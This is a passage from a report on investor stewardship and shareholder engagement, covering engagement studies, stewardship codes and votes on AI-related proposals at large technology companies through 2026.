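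Heeb and Kölbel warn against generalizing the result to costly reforms, letters from less senior people or requests without a clear threat behind them. Naming the person who can stop a model's release costs a company about as little as making a climate commitment. Holding back a finished model for six months would cost more, and the experiment gives no reason to expect that a letter would persuade a company to do it.

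### Records that investors keep themselves

Most studies of engagement have no control group, because they use records of whom an investor contacted, what it asked for and what the company did next. If the index provider had kept no control group either and had counted every commitment among its 300 companies as a success, it would have reported a success rate of 21%, even though about three quarters of the companies that committed would have done so without a letter.

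Karakaş (2015), in *Active Ownership*, summarised joint work with Elroy Dimson and Xi Li on the files of one large asset manager. The same three researchers later obtained records from PRI, which coordinates groups of investors that engage companies together. They reported the results in Dimson, Karakaş and Li's *Coordinated Engagements* (2026). Hoepner, Oikonomou and colleagues (2023), in *ESG Shareholder Engagement and Downside Risk*, used the database of a large British investor that also engages on behalf of other institutions. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance issues.)

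| Study | Records | Sample | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karakaş | One asset manager, 1999–2009 | 2,152 sequences of engagement at 613 American companies | The company made the change the manager wanted, according to the manager's file | 18% |
| Dimson and colleagues | PRI, projects begun 2007–2015 | 1,077 engagements, from a wider sample of 960 companies in 63 countries | Usually, a higher score on a scorecard than before the engagement | 52.7% |
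| Hoepner and colleagues | One British investor, 2005–2018 | 1,443 engagements at 485 companies worldwide | The company at least acknowledged the concern | 82% |

The success rates differ mainly because the studies define success differently. The British investor recorded four milestones: it raised a concern, the company acknowledged it, the company took action, and the investor closed the case as complete. 33% of engagements reached the last milestone, another 19% stopped at action, and 30% stopped at acknowledgement. The success rate is therefore 33% if success means a completed case, 52% if it means at least company action, and 82% if it means at least acknowledgement.

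PRI's scorecards use a somewhat stricter standard of evidence, since PRI kept the records itself and often commissioned consultants to do the research. But PRI and the investors chose the criteria together, and any rise in the score counted as a success, however small. The success rate also varied enormously between projects. One on forest reporting had no successes because the companies lacked the data it required. A project on climate lobbying succeeded with every company, which the researchers attributed to worldwide support for limiting the rise in temperature to 2°C. Public opinion, rather than the investors, may therefore explain much of that project's success.

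The same doubt about credit applies to the asset manager's successes. Cambridge Judge Business School (2015) lists some of them: Apple announced environmental initiatives, Yahoo! made commitments on human rights after media attention to its conduct in China, and the manufacturer Illinois Tool Works started a corporate responsibility report. Dimson, Karakaş and Li's early draft, *Active Ownership* (2012), describes a technology company that announced a recycling plan after the manager had contacted it three times. Greenpeace had made public demands of the company before the manager first contacted it. The manager may well have helped, but its file cannot show how much.

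Another problem, according to Heeb and Kölbel, is that managers choose their own requests. A manager might learn at a meeting in January that a company is drafting its first report on AI risk, ask for such a report in February, and record a success when the company publishes it in May. Clients like to see successes, and large managers have the access to find easy ones. The PRI data fit this concern to some extent. Companies in PRI projects already had better ESG ratings than comparable companies, and the better-rated companies in the projects were more likely to do what investors asked.

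Investors could easily achieve such successes with an AI developer, because developers often publish safety documents and an investor that asked for one would seldom wait long. If a scorecard gave points for published policies, the developer's score would then rise whether or not it had changed how it decides to release a model.

### What made success more likely

Despite these problems, the records are useful for comparing engagements, and the clearest difference is in leadership. In some PRI projects, every investor had the same responsibilities. In others, one or more lead investors handled contact with each company while the rest supported them. Dimson and colleagues found success rates of 32.8% without a leader and 72.6% with one. After they adjusted for the kinds of companies and investors involved, a gap of 23 to 31 percentage points remained.

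PRI, not the investors, decided which projects had leaders, which removes one source of bias. However, its decision depended mostly on the date. No project had a leader before 2010 and nearly all did from June 2012, so the comparison is partly between earlier and later years. The researchers therefore looked separately at 2010 to mid-2012, when PRI ran both kinds, and still found an advantage for projects with leaders, though a smaller one. They also found that having an investor who resembled a typical leader made no difference in the leaderless groups, which suggests that appointing a leader helped. The study is weaker evidence than random assignment would give, but it is the best available on how to organise a coalition.

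Working with others also seemed to help in the asset manager's older files. Its engagements on environmental and social issues succeeded 45.2% of the time when it worked with others and 2.8% of the time when it worked alone. Some of that gap probably arose because others joined efforts that were already succeeding. Coalitions don't always work. Dimson and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Song and Szewczyk that found limited effects from a list of target companies published by the Council of Institutional Investors.

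In the PRI records, asset managers led engagements more often than asset owners did, which complicates the idea that large asset owners are better placed to pay for stewardship. Of the managers who joined a project, 61 of 121 led at least one engagement, compared with 24 of 87 asset owners. Managers had an incentive to lead that fee calculations omit, because clients gave them more money to manage after successful engagements. Investors with experience of leading gained even more. Asset owners also contributed, as groups with more public pension funds succeeded more often. Groups with more private pension funds did worse, possibly because fewer private funds employ staff for this work.

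Lead investors did better when they came from the same country as the company, particularly where reliable information about companies was scarce. For most AI developers that would mean an American lead investor, though Sarasin, a lead investor in the Collective Impact Coalition's engagement with Alphabet, is British. American law makes leading an engagement less attractive, because investors who agree to act together to influence a company may count as a single "group" and have to disclose what they are doing.

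The request and the company's history mattered too. In Karakaş's summary, 24% of engagements on corporate governance succeeded, compared with 13% of those on environmental and social issues, which also took more rounds of contact (3.7 against 2.2). Companies complied more often if they had a reputation to protect and the means to make the change. Those that had complied before were also more likely to comply again. This could mean that investors should start with a small request and build up, or equally that some companies are more agreeable than others.

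By these standards, asking a developer to give a board committee responsibility for AI risk looks promising, while getting it to change how it trains models looks much harder. Time is a problem in either case, because successful engagements took nearly a year and a half on average, long enough for an AI developer to release several models.

The PRI groups held only 1.4% of a target's shares on average, and the size of their holding had little bearing on whether they succeeded. They cannot have won by outvoting anyone, which is mildly encouraging for shareholders of founder-controlled developers, who cannot outvote the founders. But directors of an ordinary company who ignore such a group risk other shareholders joining it to vote them out at the next election, whereas Alphabet's and Meta's directors can be fairly sure that their founders will keep them in place.

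### Whether shareholders gained

If engagement raises a company's value, a manager can defend it to clients without discussing its effect on the rest of the portfolio. In the asset manager's files, the share prices of successfully engaged companies rose 7.1% more than those of companies of similar size in the year after engagement began. Share prices did not react to unsuccessful engagements. Dimson and colleagues found that companies in PRI projects with leaders had yearly returns, relative to a benchmark, that were 4.7 percentage points higher in the first two years than before. They found no significant change for companies in projects without leaders.

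These figures probably overstate the benefits of engagement. A company whose business is improving can more easily afford to agree to investors' requests, so good performance may explain the successful engagement rather than result from it. Dimson and colleagues tested several other explanations, including skilled stock-picking and a natural recovery after a bad spell, and thought them unlikely. Yet when Kölbel and Heeb assigned letters at random, they detected no effect on company value. One letter is a much weaker treatment than two years of meetings, so the results don't flatly contradict each other, but the experiment doesn't support the idea that engagement pays for itself.

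Hoepner and colleagues' study of large losses is more relevant to an investor worried about AI accidents. They used value at risk, a measure of how much a share loses in its worst periods, and compared each company with others of similar size in the same country and industry. Value at risk fell by 9% of its standard deviation, relative to the comparison companies, after engagements in which the company at least acknowledged the concern, but it did not fall when the company acknowledged nothing. Environmental engagements had the largest effect, and governance engagements had no effect on average.

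The researchers also report that environmental incidents fell by 26% at the companies whose risk fell most. This does not show that engagement reduced incidents, because the researchers picked out these companies for having shares that had become safer, and a run of years without accidents would make any share look safer. The comparison with similar companies is better evidence, though the investor had still chosen which companies to approach.

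Hoepner and colleagues point out that engagement might work mainly by making a rare disaster less likely, in which case a study covering a few years would miss most of the benefit. The same problem applies to AI. If shareholder pressure reduced the yearly chance of a catastrophic accident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, share prices over the next four years would almost certainly look the same as if it had achieved nothing. Researchers could only judge such pressure by intermediate steps, such as whether a developer delayed a release after a failed test, and these are far harder to measure than emissions.

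### What the codes themselves changed

Investors could have done everything described so far without a stewardship code. The FRC commissioned *The Influence of the UK Stewardship Code 2020 on practice and reporting* from Tilba, Wilson and colleagues to learn whether the 2020 edition of the UK Code had changed anything. In mid-2021 they surveyed 51 asset managers and interviewed people at 18 managers and nine asset owners. Of the managers surveyed, 61% thought the Code had made engagement moderately better, 16% thought it had made it very much better, and none thought it had made it worse. About three quarters had increased their research budgets in the previous year or two.

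Everyone in the study had applied to join the Code and was waiting for the FRC's decision. Their answers were anonymous, so they had little reason to flatter the regulator, but people who have just spent months on an application are likely to think the scheme worthwhile. The researchers did not compare them with investors who stayed out, or ask companies whether anything had changed. Some interviewees said they found it hard to tell what a good outcome looked like or whether their organisation had caused it. The study is reasonable evidence that signatories hired staff and reorganised their teams, but a survey of applicants cannot support the title of the FRC's announcement, *New research shows positive impact of revised Stewardship Code*.

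The evidence from Japan is firmer because votes are recorded. Japan introduced its code in February 2014, and *The impact of Japan's stewardship code on shareholder voting* (Tsukioka, 2020) examined the results of company meetings from 2010 to 2016. Trust banks and insurers that had accepted the code became more likely to oppose the appointment of chief executives and other top directors, but only at companies they did not also lend to. This fits the argument that investors go easy on companies they do business with. Tsukioka had to use the overall result of each vote because individual investors' earlier votes were not public.

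A 2017 amendment to Japan's stewardship code encouraged institutions to publish how they vote. Yoshikawa and Uchida studied 7,887 proposals at 495 large companies and found more opposition in director elections afterwards, according to AlphaGalileo's *Enhancing Shareholder Accountability*. Getting investors to publish their votes may have more effect than asking them to describe their efforts. But Japan also introduced a governance code for companies in 2015, among other changes, and a study that compares votes before and after the amendment cannot easily separate the effects of the two codes.

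Comparing countries provides some evidence about the effect of stewardship codes, because countries adopted them in different years. Shiraishi, Ikeda and colleagues (2019), in *Stewardship Code, Institutional Investors, and Firm Value*, followed listed companies in 56 countries, 13 of which had introduced a code. In those 13 countries, companies with high institutional ownership became more valuable after the code was introduced. But governments often adopt a code to attract foreign investors, and they pass other reforms for the same purpose. Those reforms would also raise the value of companies that institutions own.

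A more recent cross-country study (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) suggests that codes might also work by attracting foreign investors. After a country adopted a code, shareholders at some of its companies voted against management more often in contested situations. The change came mainly from American institutions, and much less from local investors. The code seems to have led the American institutions to invest in more of the country's companies, and they brought their voting habits with them.

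If that is right, a code changes a company partly by changing who owns it. This effect would add little at American AI developers, because American institutions already hold their shares. The Japanese results might apply better. If investment managers had to publish and explain their votes on AI proposals, more of them might oppose the board, at least where they had no other business with the company.

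## What shareholder pressure on AI developers has achieved so far

Shareholders of American companies have voted on dozens of AI proposals since 2022. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 proposals across the market in 2024, 18 in 2025 and 20 in 2026, and reported that none of those voted on had won a majority. The median AI proposal in 2026 won about 10% of the vote, and the most popular won 26%.

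### Falling support

Most AI proposals go to Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. Glass Lewis, one of the two dominant proxy advisers, reports in *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) that average support at the three companies fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026.

The fall in support for AI proposals between 2025 and 2026 mostly reflects which proposals were on the ballot. Where shareholders voted on the same proposal in both years, support changed little. A request for a report on the data used to train AI won 12.4% at Alphabet in 2025 and 12.3% in 2026, while at Meta it rose from 9.9% to 10.2%. At Amazon, support for a report on how data centres affect the company's climate targets fell from 20.1% to 18.4%. The larger drop after 2024 came while support for environmental and social proposals was falling across the American market. In *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder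 Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025*, Hong found that AI proposals followed this trend but lost less support than the rest, apart from the few AI proposals on environmental issues.

Glass Lewis also reports support of just 0.001% for a proposal that Amazon set up an AI advisory council, and takes it as a sign that investors are reluctant to override boards. A simpler explanation is that the proposal, United for Respect's *AI Advisory Council Amazon Floor Resolution 2026* (2026), was a floor resolution, which a shareholder raises at the meeting itself and which does not appear in the printed materials. Nearly all shareholders vote in advance, so they had no chance to support it. Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023) records a similar result for a floor proposal on executives' share awards, which received 8,959 votes in favour and 12.8 billion against. If Glass Lewis included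 the Amazon result in its 2026 average, leaving it out would raise that average to 8.4% at most.

### What the proposals asked for

Very few AI proposals concern severe risks from advanced models, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or an AI agent that its developer can no longer control. Hong, who works for the other dominant proxy adviser, ISS, lists the subjects of proposals from 2022 to mid-2025. Most were social: child safety, misinformation, targeted advertising, privacy, discrimination and the effect of automation on jobs. Others dealt with the energy and water that data centres use. The list includes surveillance and weapons development but has no category for loss of control or catastrophic misuse.

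Requests for board oversight come closest to addressing severe risks, because a committee responsible for AI would have to consider them along with everything else. In 2026 SHARE, a Canadian investor group, asked Alphabet on behalf of a church pension plan to write AI oversight into its audit committee's charter. The proposal won 3.7% of the vote. Shareholders may have objected more to the choice of committee than to the aim, since Glass Lewis notes concern that audit committees already have too much to do. The vote is therefore weak evidence of how shareholders would respond to a well-designed proposal on, for example, outside testing of dangerous capabilities.

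Microsoft's shareholders also support some subjects much more than others. Microsoft (2025) published these results for its December 2025 meeting:

| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| Report on data operations in human rights hotspots | 27.5% |
| Report on human rights due diligence | 26.3% |
| Report on oversight of data used in AI | 13.4% |
| Report on AI tools for oil and gas production | 8.8% |
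| Report on censorship in generative AI | 0.7% |

A year earlier, Microsoft shareholders had rejected three proposals on AI risks, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals to further study AI’s risks to its business*. The two human rights proposals in 2025 followed a summer of criticism and protests over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft technology, according to GeekWire. Shareholders seem to support proposals about a specific, well-publicised problem more than general requests about AI.

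### How much founder control explains

Alphabet's founders could have defeated all of these proposals by themselves, so the overall results are a poor measure of what other shareholders wanted. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, an analysis of the company's filings, allows a better estimate of their views.

The shares carried 14,181 million votes, and holders of 91.3% of those votes took part. The founders held 52.9% of all votes and the other participating holders had 38.4%, or about 42% of the votes represented. If the founders opposed every proposal, the 3.7% overall support for audit-committee oversight amounts to about 9% support among independent holders, and the 12.3% for the report on training data amounts to about 29%.

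The second figure is slightly too low. According to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), the turnout includes 580 million broker non-votes, from shares whose owners gave their broker no instructions. These shares count towards attendance, but brokers cannot vote them on shareholder proposals. Excluding them leaves 12,370 million votes on each proposal, about 7,502 million from the founders and 4,868 million from everyone else. Dividing the votes in favour by 4,868 million gives the last column below.

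| Alphabet proposal, 2026 | Votes in favour (millions) | Overall support | Independent support |
|---|---|---|---|
| One share, one vote | 3,847 | 31.1% | 79% |
| Report on oversight of AI training data | 1,511 | 12.2% | 31% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 1,146 | 9.3% | 24% |
| AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 461 | 3.7% | 9% |
| Report on water use and AI | 185 | 1.5% | 4% |

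The overall percentages count abstentions in the total, so the training-data proposal has 12.2% here and 12.3% in Glass Lewis's analysis. Other insiders also hold some of the ten-vote shares. If they all voted with the founders, independent support would be 37.6% for the training-data report and 11.5% for audit-committee oversight.

All four AI proposals would have failed even if the founders had not voted. Founder control did defeat the request for equal voting rights, which received about four in five outside votes. Outside shareholders are therefore willing to oppose the board, but most chose not to on AI.

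Results at companies without a controlling founder support this. The proposal for a report on training data won 13.4% of the vote at Microsoft, and PRI's *Report on data usage oversight in AI offerings at AMAZON.COM, INC* records 10.8% for it at Amazon in 2025. Both are far below the 31% of outside votes it won at Alphabet. Some investors may vote more freely when the founders' votes already decide the result, or they may trust a board less when they cannot remove it. The Alphabet version came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group, so interest in the subject extends beyond the church and labour funds that file most AI proposals.

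Majority Action calculated independent support for 18 AI proposals in 2025. Eight had more than 20%, including five with more than 30%, and the other ten had 20% or less. A board that cares about its shareholders' opinion would notice a minority of more than 20%.

Alphabet's shareholders could also have taken the stronger step of voting against a director. Investors worried about AI oversight could have opposed Roger Ferguson, who chairs both the audit committee and the newer risk and compliance committee, but he received 98.5% support. Even if all the votes against him and abstentions came from outside shareholders, they made up less than 4% of outside shareholders' votes. On the same assumption, John Hennessy, who chairs the governance committee and has been a director since 2004, would have lost about 38%. This suggests that outside shareholders do vote against some directors, but apparently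 not because of concerns about AI.

### Proposals that never reached a vote

Vote counts don't include proposals that companies kept off the ballot. In 2025, when SEC staff still reviewed exclusions, Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals. The staff agreed with the company on five, the proponents withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026, after the staff had stopped giving its view on most requests, Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached a vote.

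At the 2025 rate, about two of the seven proposals in 2026 would have gone to a shareholder vote. The numbers are small, and the 2026 proposals may have been weaker, but Amazon's record suggests that the review had kept the company from excluding some proposals.

The rest of the market did not follow Amazon, and Zepralka and colleagues found no materially higher rate of exclusion in 2026, partly because companies feared that proponents would sue. Alphabet filed one exclusion notice in both 2025 and 2026, while Meta filed two in 2025 and none in 2026. But shareholders submitted fewer proposals in 2026, about 789 compared with 951 in 2025, and some may have decided that filing was no longer worth the effort.

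Some Amazon shareholders escalated, blaming the nominating and governance committee for the omitted proposals and for failing to engage with the people who filed them, according to PRI's *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)*. Stonesifer had been on the board since 1997. All the nominees still won a majority, according to Barchart's *Amazon.com shareholders back board as Jassy touts AI, AWS growth*.

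### What the largest investors do

Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams, who work for PRI, report that 66% of respondents to a poll at its London anniversary event thought AI risk could do at least as much damage over the next five years as climate risk. People who attend a responsible-investment event are more likely than most investors to hold that view.

Few large American investors have written such concern into their voting policies. In February 2026 Majority Action found that none of the 25 largest US asset managers or the 25 largest US public pension funds explicitly mentioned AI in theirs. These investors can still support an AI proposal under a general policy on risk or disclosure. But a company cannot tell in advance what would lead them to vote against it, and a client cannot easily check whether its manager voted consistently.

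A single asset manager can visibly change the level of support for a proposal. BlackRock, Alphabet's largest disclosed outside shareholder, held 2.5% of all votes, or about 7% of the votes cast by outside shareholders. If BlackRock opposed the audit-committee proposal, switching its vote would have raised support among outside shareholders from 9% to about 17%, though overall support would still have been under 7%.

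Asset managers' own voting policies will probably matter more in future. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo have replaced proxy advisers with internal AI systems, and Glass Lewis plans to stop offering its standard voting guidelines after the 2026 season. A policy that doesn't mention AI risk gives an AI system little guidance on how to vote on proposals about it.

Some large pension funds engage companies on AI, mainly about jobs. The Californian teachers' fund CalSTRS talked to executives at 18 companies in 2025 about AI's effects on workers in sectors such as retail and health care. Connecticut's pension funds have asked companies similar questions. Majority Action describes these engagements as mostly a way to gather information, so they have probably changed little at the companies so far.

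### What companies agreed to

Shareholders often withdraw a proposal when the company offers a concession, and these deals are a better sign of influence than votes. In 2024 SHARE withdrew a proposal at UnitedHealth, an American health-care company that uses AI. In return, UnitedHealth agreed to publish a report within the next quarter on its ethical guidelines, its limits on AI and the ways people can complain or ask for a review.

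SHARE's broader concern was that AI systems might deny patients coverage automatically, or that employees might feel pressured to accept their recommendations. The report could help patients and investors hold UnitedHealth to its own rules, but the company promised only to describe how it uses AI and did not commit to changing any coverage decisions.

The union federation AFL-CIO's index funds asked Disney and Comcast for reports on AI ethics, and both companies responded with disclosure. AI had been central to the Hollywood strikes of 2023, however, so managers there already had a reason to explain themselves. At Apple, the funds' proposal went to a vote and won 37.5%, after which the chief executive announced that the company would disclose more. This is probably the clearest example of a vote leading to a response from a large technology company.

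Alphabet created its risk and compliance committee in October 2025 and cited it when opposing the audit-committee proposal. The committee met once that year. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits the proposal with prompting the company to act before the vote, but its only evidence is that the proposal and the committee overlap in subject. Alphabet could have had many reasons to create a committee that covers all its risks and legal obligations.

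Microsoft's changes after media reports about the Israeli military's use of its technology went further than a new policy document. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), Microsoft's first review did not identify misuse of its technology, but a second found that the military had used its cloud to store mass surveillance data on Palestinians. Investors had pressed for better checks, but they acknowledge that the second review came only after media reports. Employees had been raising the same risks since 2024. Investors may have added to the pressure, though the journalists seem to have mattered more.

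In the World Benchmarking Alliance's 2023 ratings, 44 of 200 digital technology companies disclosed the principles they follow when they develop, use or buy AI. SHARE, which takes part in the Alliance's Collective Impact Coalition, called this an improvement on previous years.

It is hard to credit the coalition with much of that improvement, since it had started only in 2022. ChatGPT also appeared late that year, and many companies then had their own reasons to publish something about AI. The European Union's AI Act has since made some governance practices a legal requirement, and it can apply to companies outside the EU if their AI affects people there. Companies can also publish principles without following them. The coalition seems to recognise this, since it now asks how companies apply the principles to individual products. Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams call the coalition an excellent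 example of what investors can do, but cite no company that changed its conduct because of it.

Microsoft agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027, even if the SEC abolishes its shareholder proposal rule, according to *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026). The National Legal and Policy Center obtained this commitment in a settlement and filed the same request at Oracle, according to *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026). The SEC's plans make the commitment more valuable, but it protects a way for shareholders to raise AI issues and does not change how Microsoft handles AI.

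No developer changed how it trains, tests or releases a model in any of these cases. Anthropic made such a change when it delayed training in November 2026, but no shareholder is known to have asked for it.

### After the incidents of 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 gave investors a specific problem to raise. In late July, after the security incident at OpenAI, senior staff from the largest AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to slow AI development so that safety and security could catch up (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). Investors had fewer ways to press OpenAI because it is still private.

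SOC Investment Group, a labour-linked organisation, was one of the more active investor groups on AI that year. Its letters dealt mainly with companies selling shares to the public. In May and June it raised SpaceX's accounting and disclosures with the SEC and urged investors to be cautious. In October it asked three of the banks handling Anthropic's share sale to postpone it. On 10 November it urged investors to be cautious about that sale too, and Anthropic listed nine days later.

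SOC Investment Group has also filed some of the first AI proposals for the 2027 meetings, at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Its publication *Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that the leading developers themselves see "significant, and perhaps existential, risks to society", but the four proposals concern the companies' return on their AI spending. SOC wants the companies to disclose their revenue from AI and the revenue they would need to justify the investment.

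That question may win more votes than a proposal about safety, because every shareholder has an interest in the answer. If the figures are poor, a company might lower risk by building fewer data centres, or raise it by releasing products sooner to bring in money.

Microsoft's shareholders will vote again on the human rights due diligence proposal on 8 December 2026. The filers hold more than $300 million of shares, compared with $80 million a year earlier. They point to Palantir, a data-analysis company that works with governments, where 56% of non-insider investors supported a human rights impact assessment. That vote suggests that a proposal about how customers use a company's technology can win support from most outside shareholders.

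The proposal for audit-committee oversight at Alphabet has poorer prospects because it won less than 5% at its last vote. The SEC's current rule lets a company leave out a proposal with so little support, so Alphabet can keep this one off its 2027 ballot even if the rule survives.
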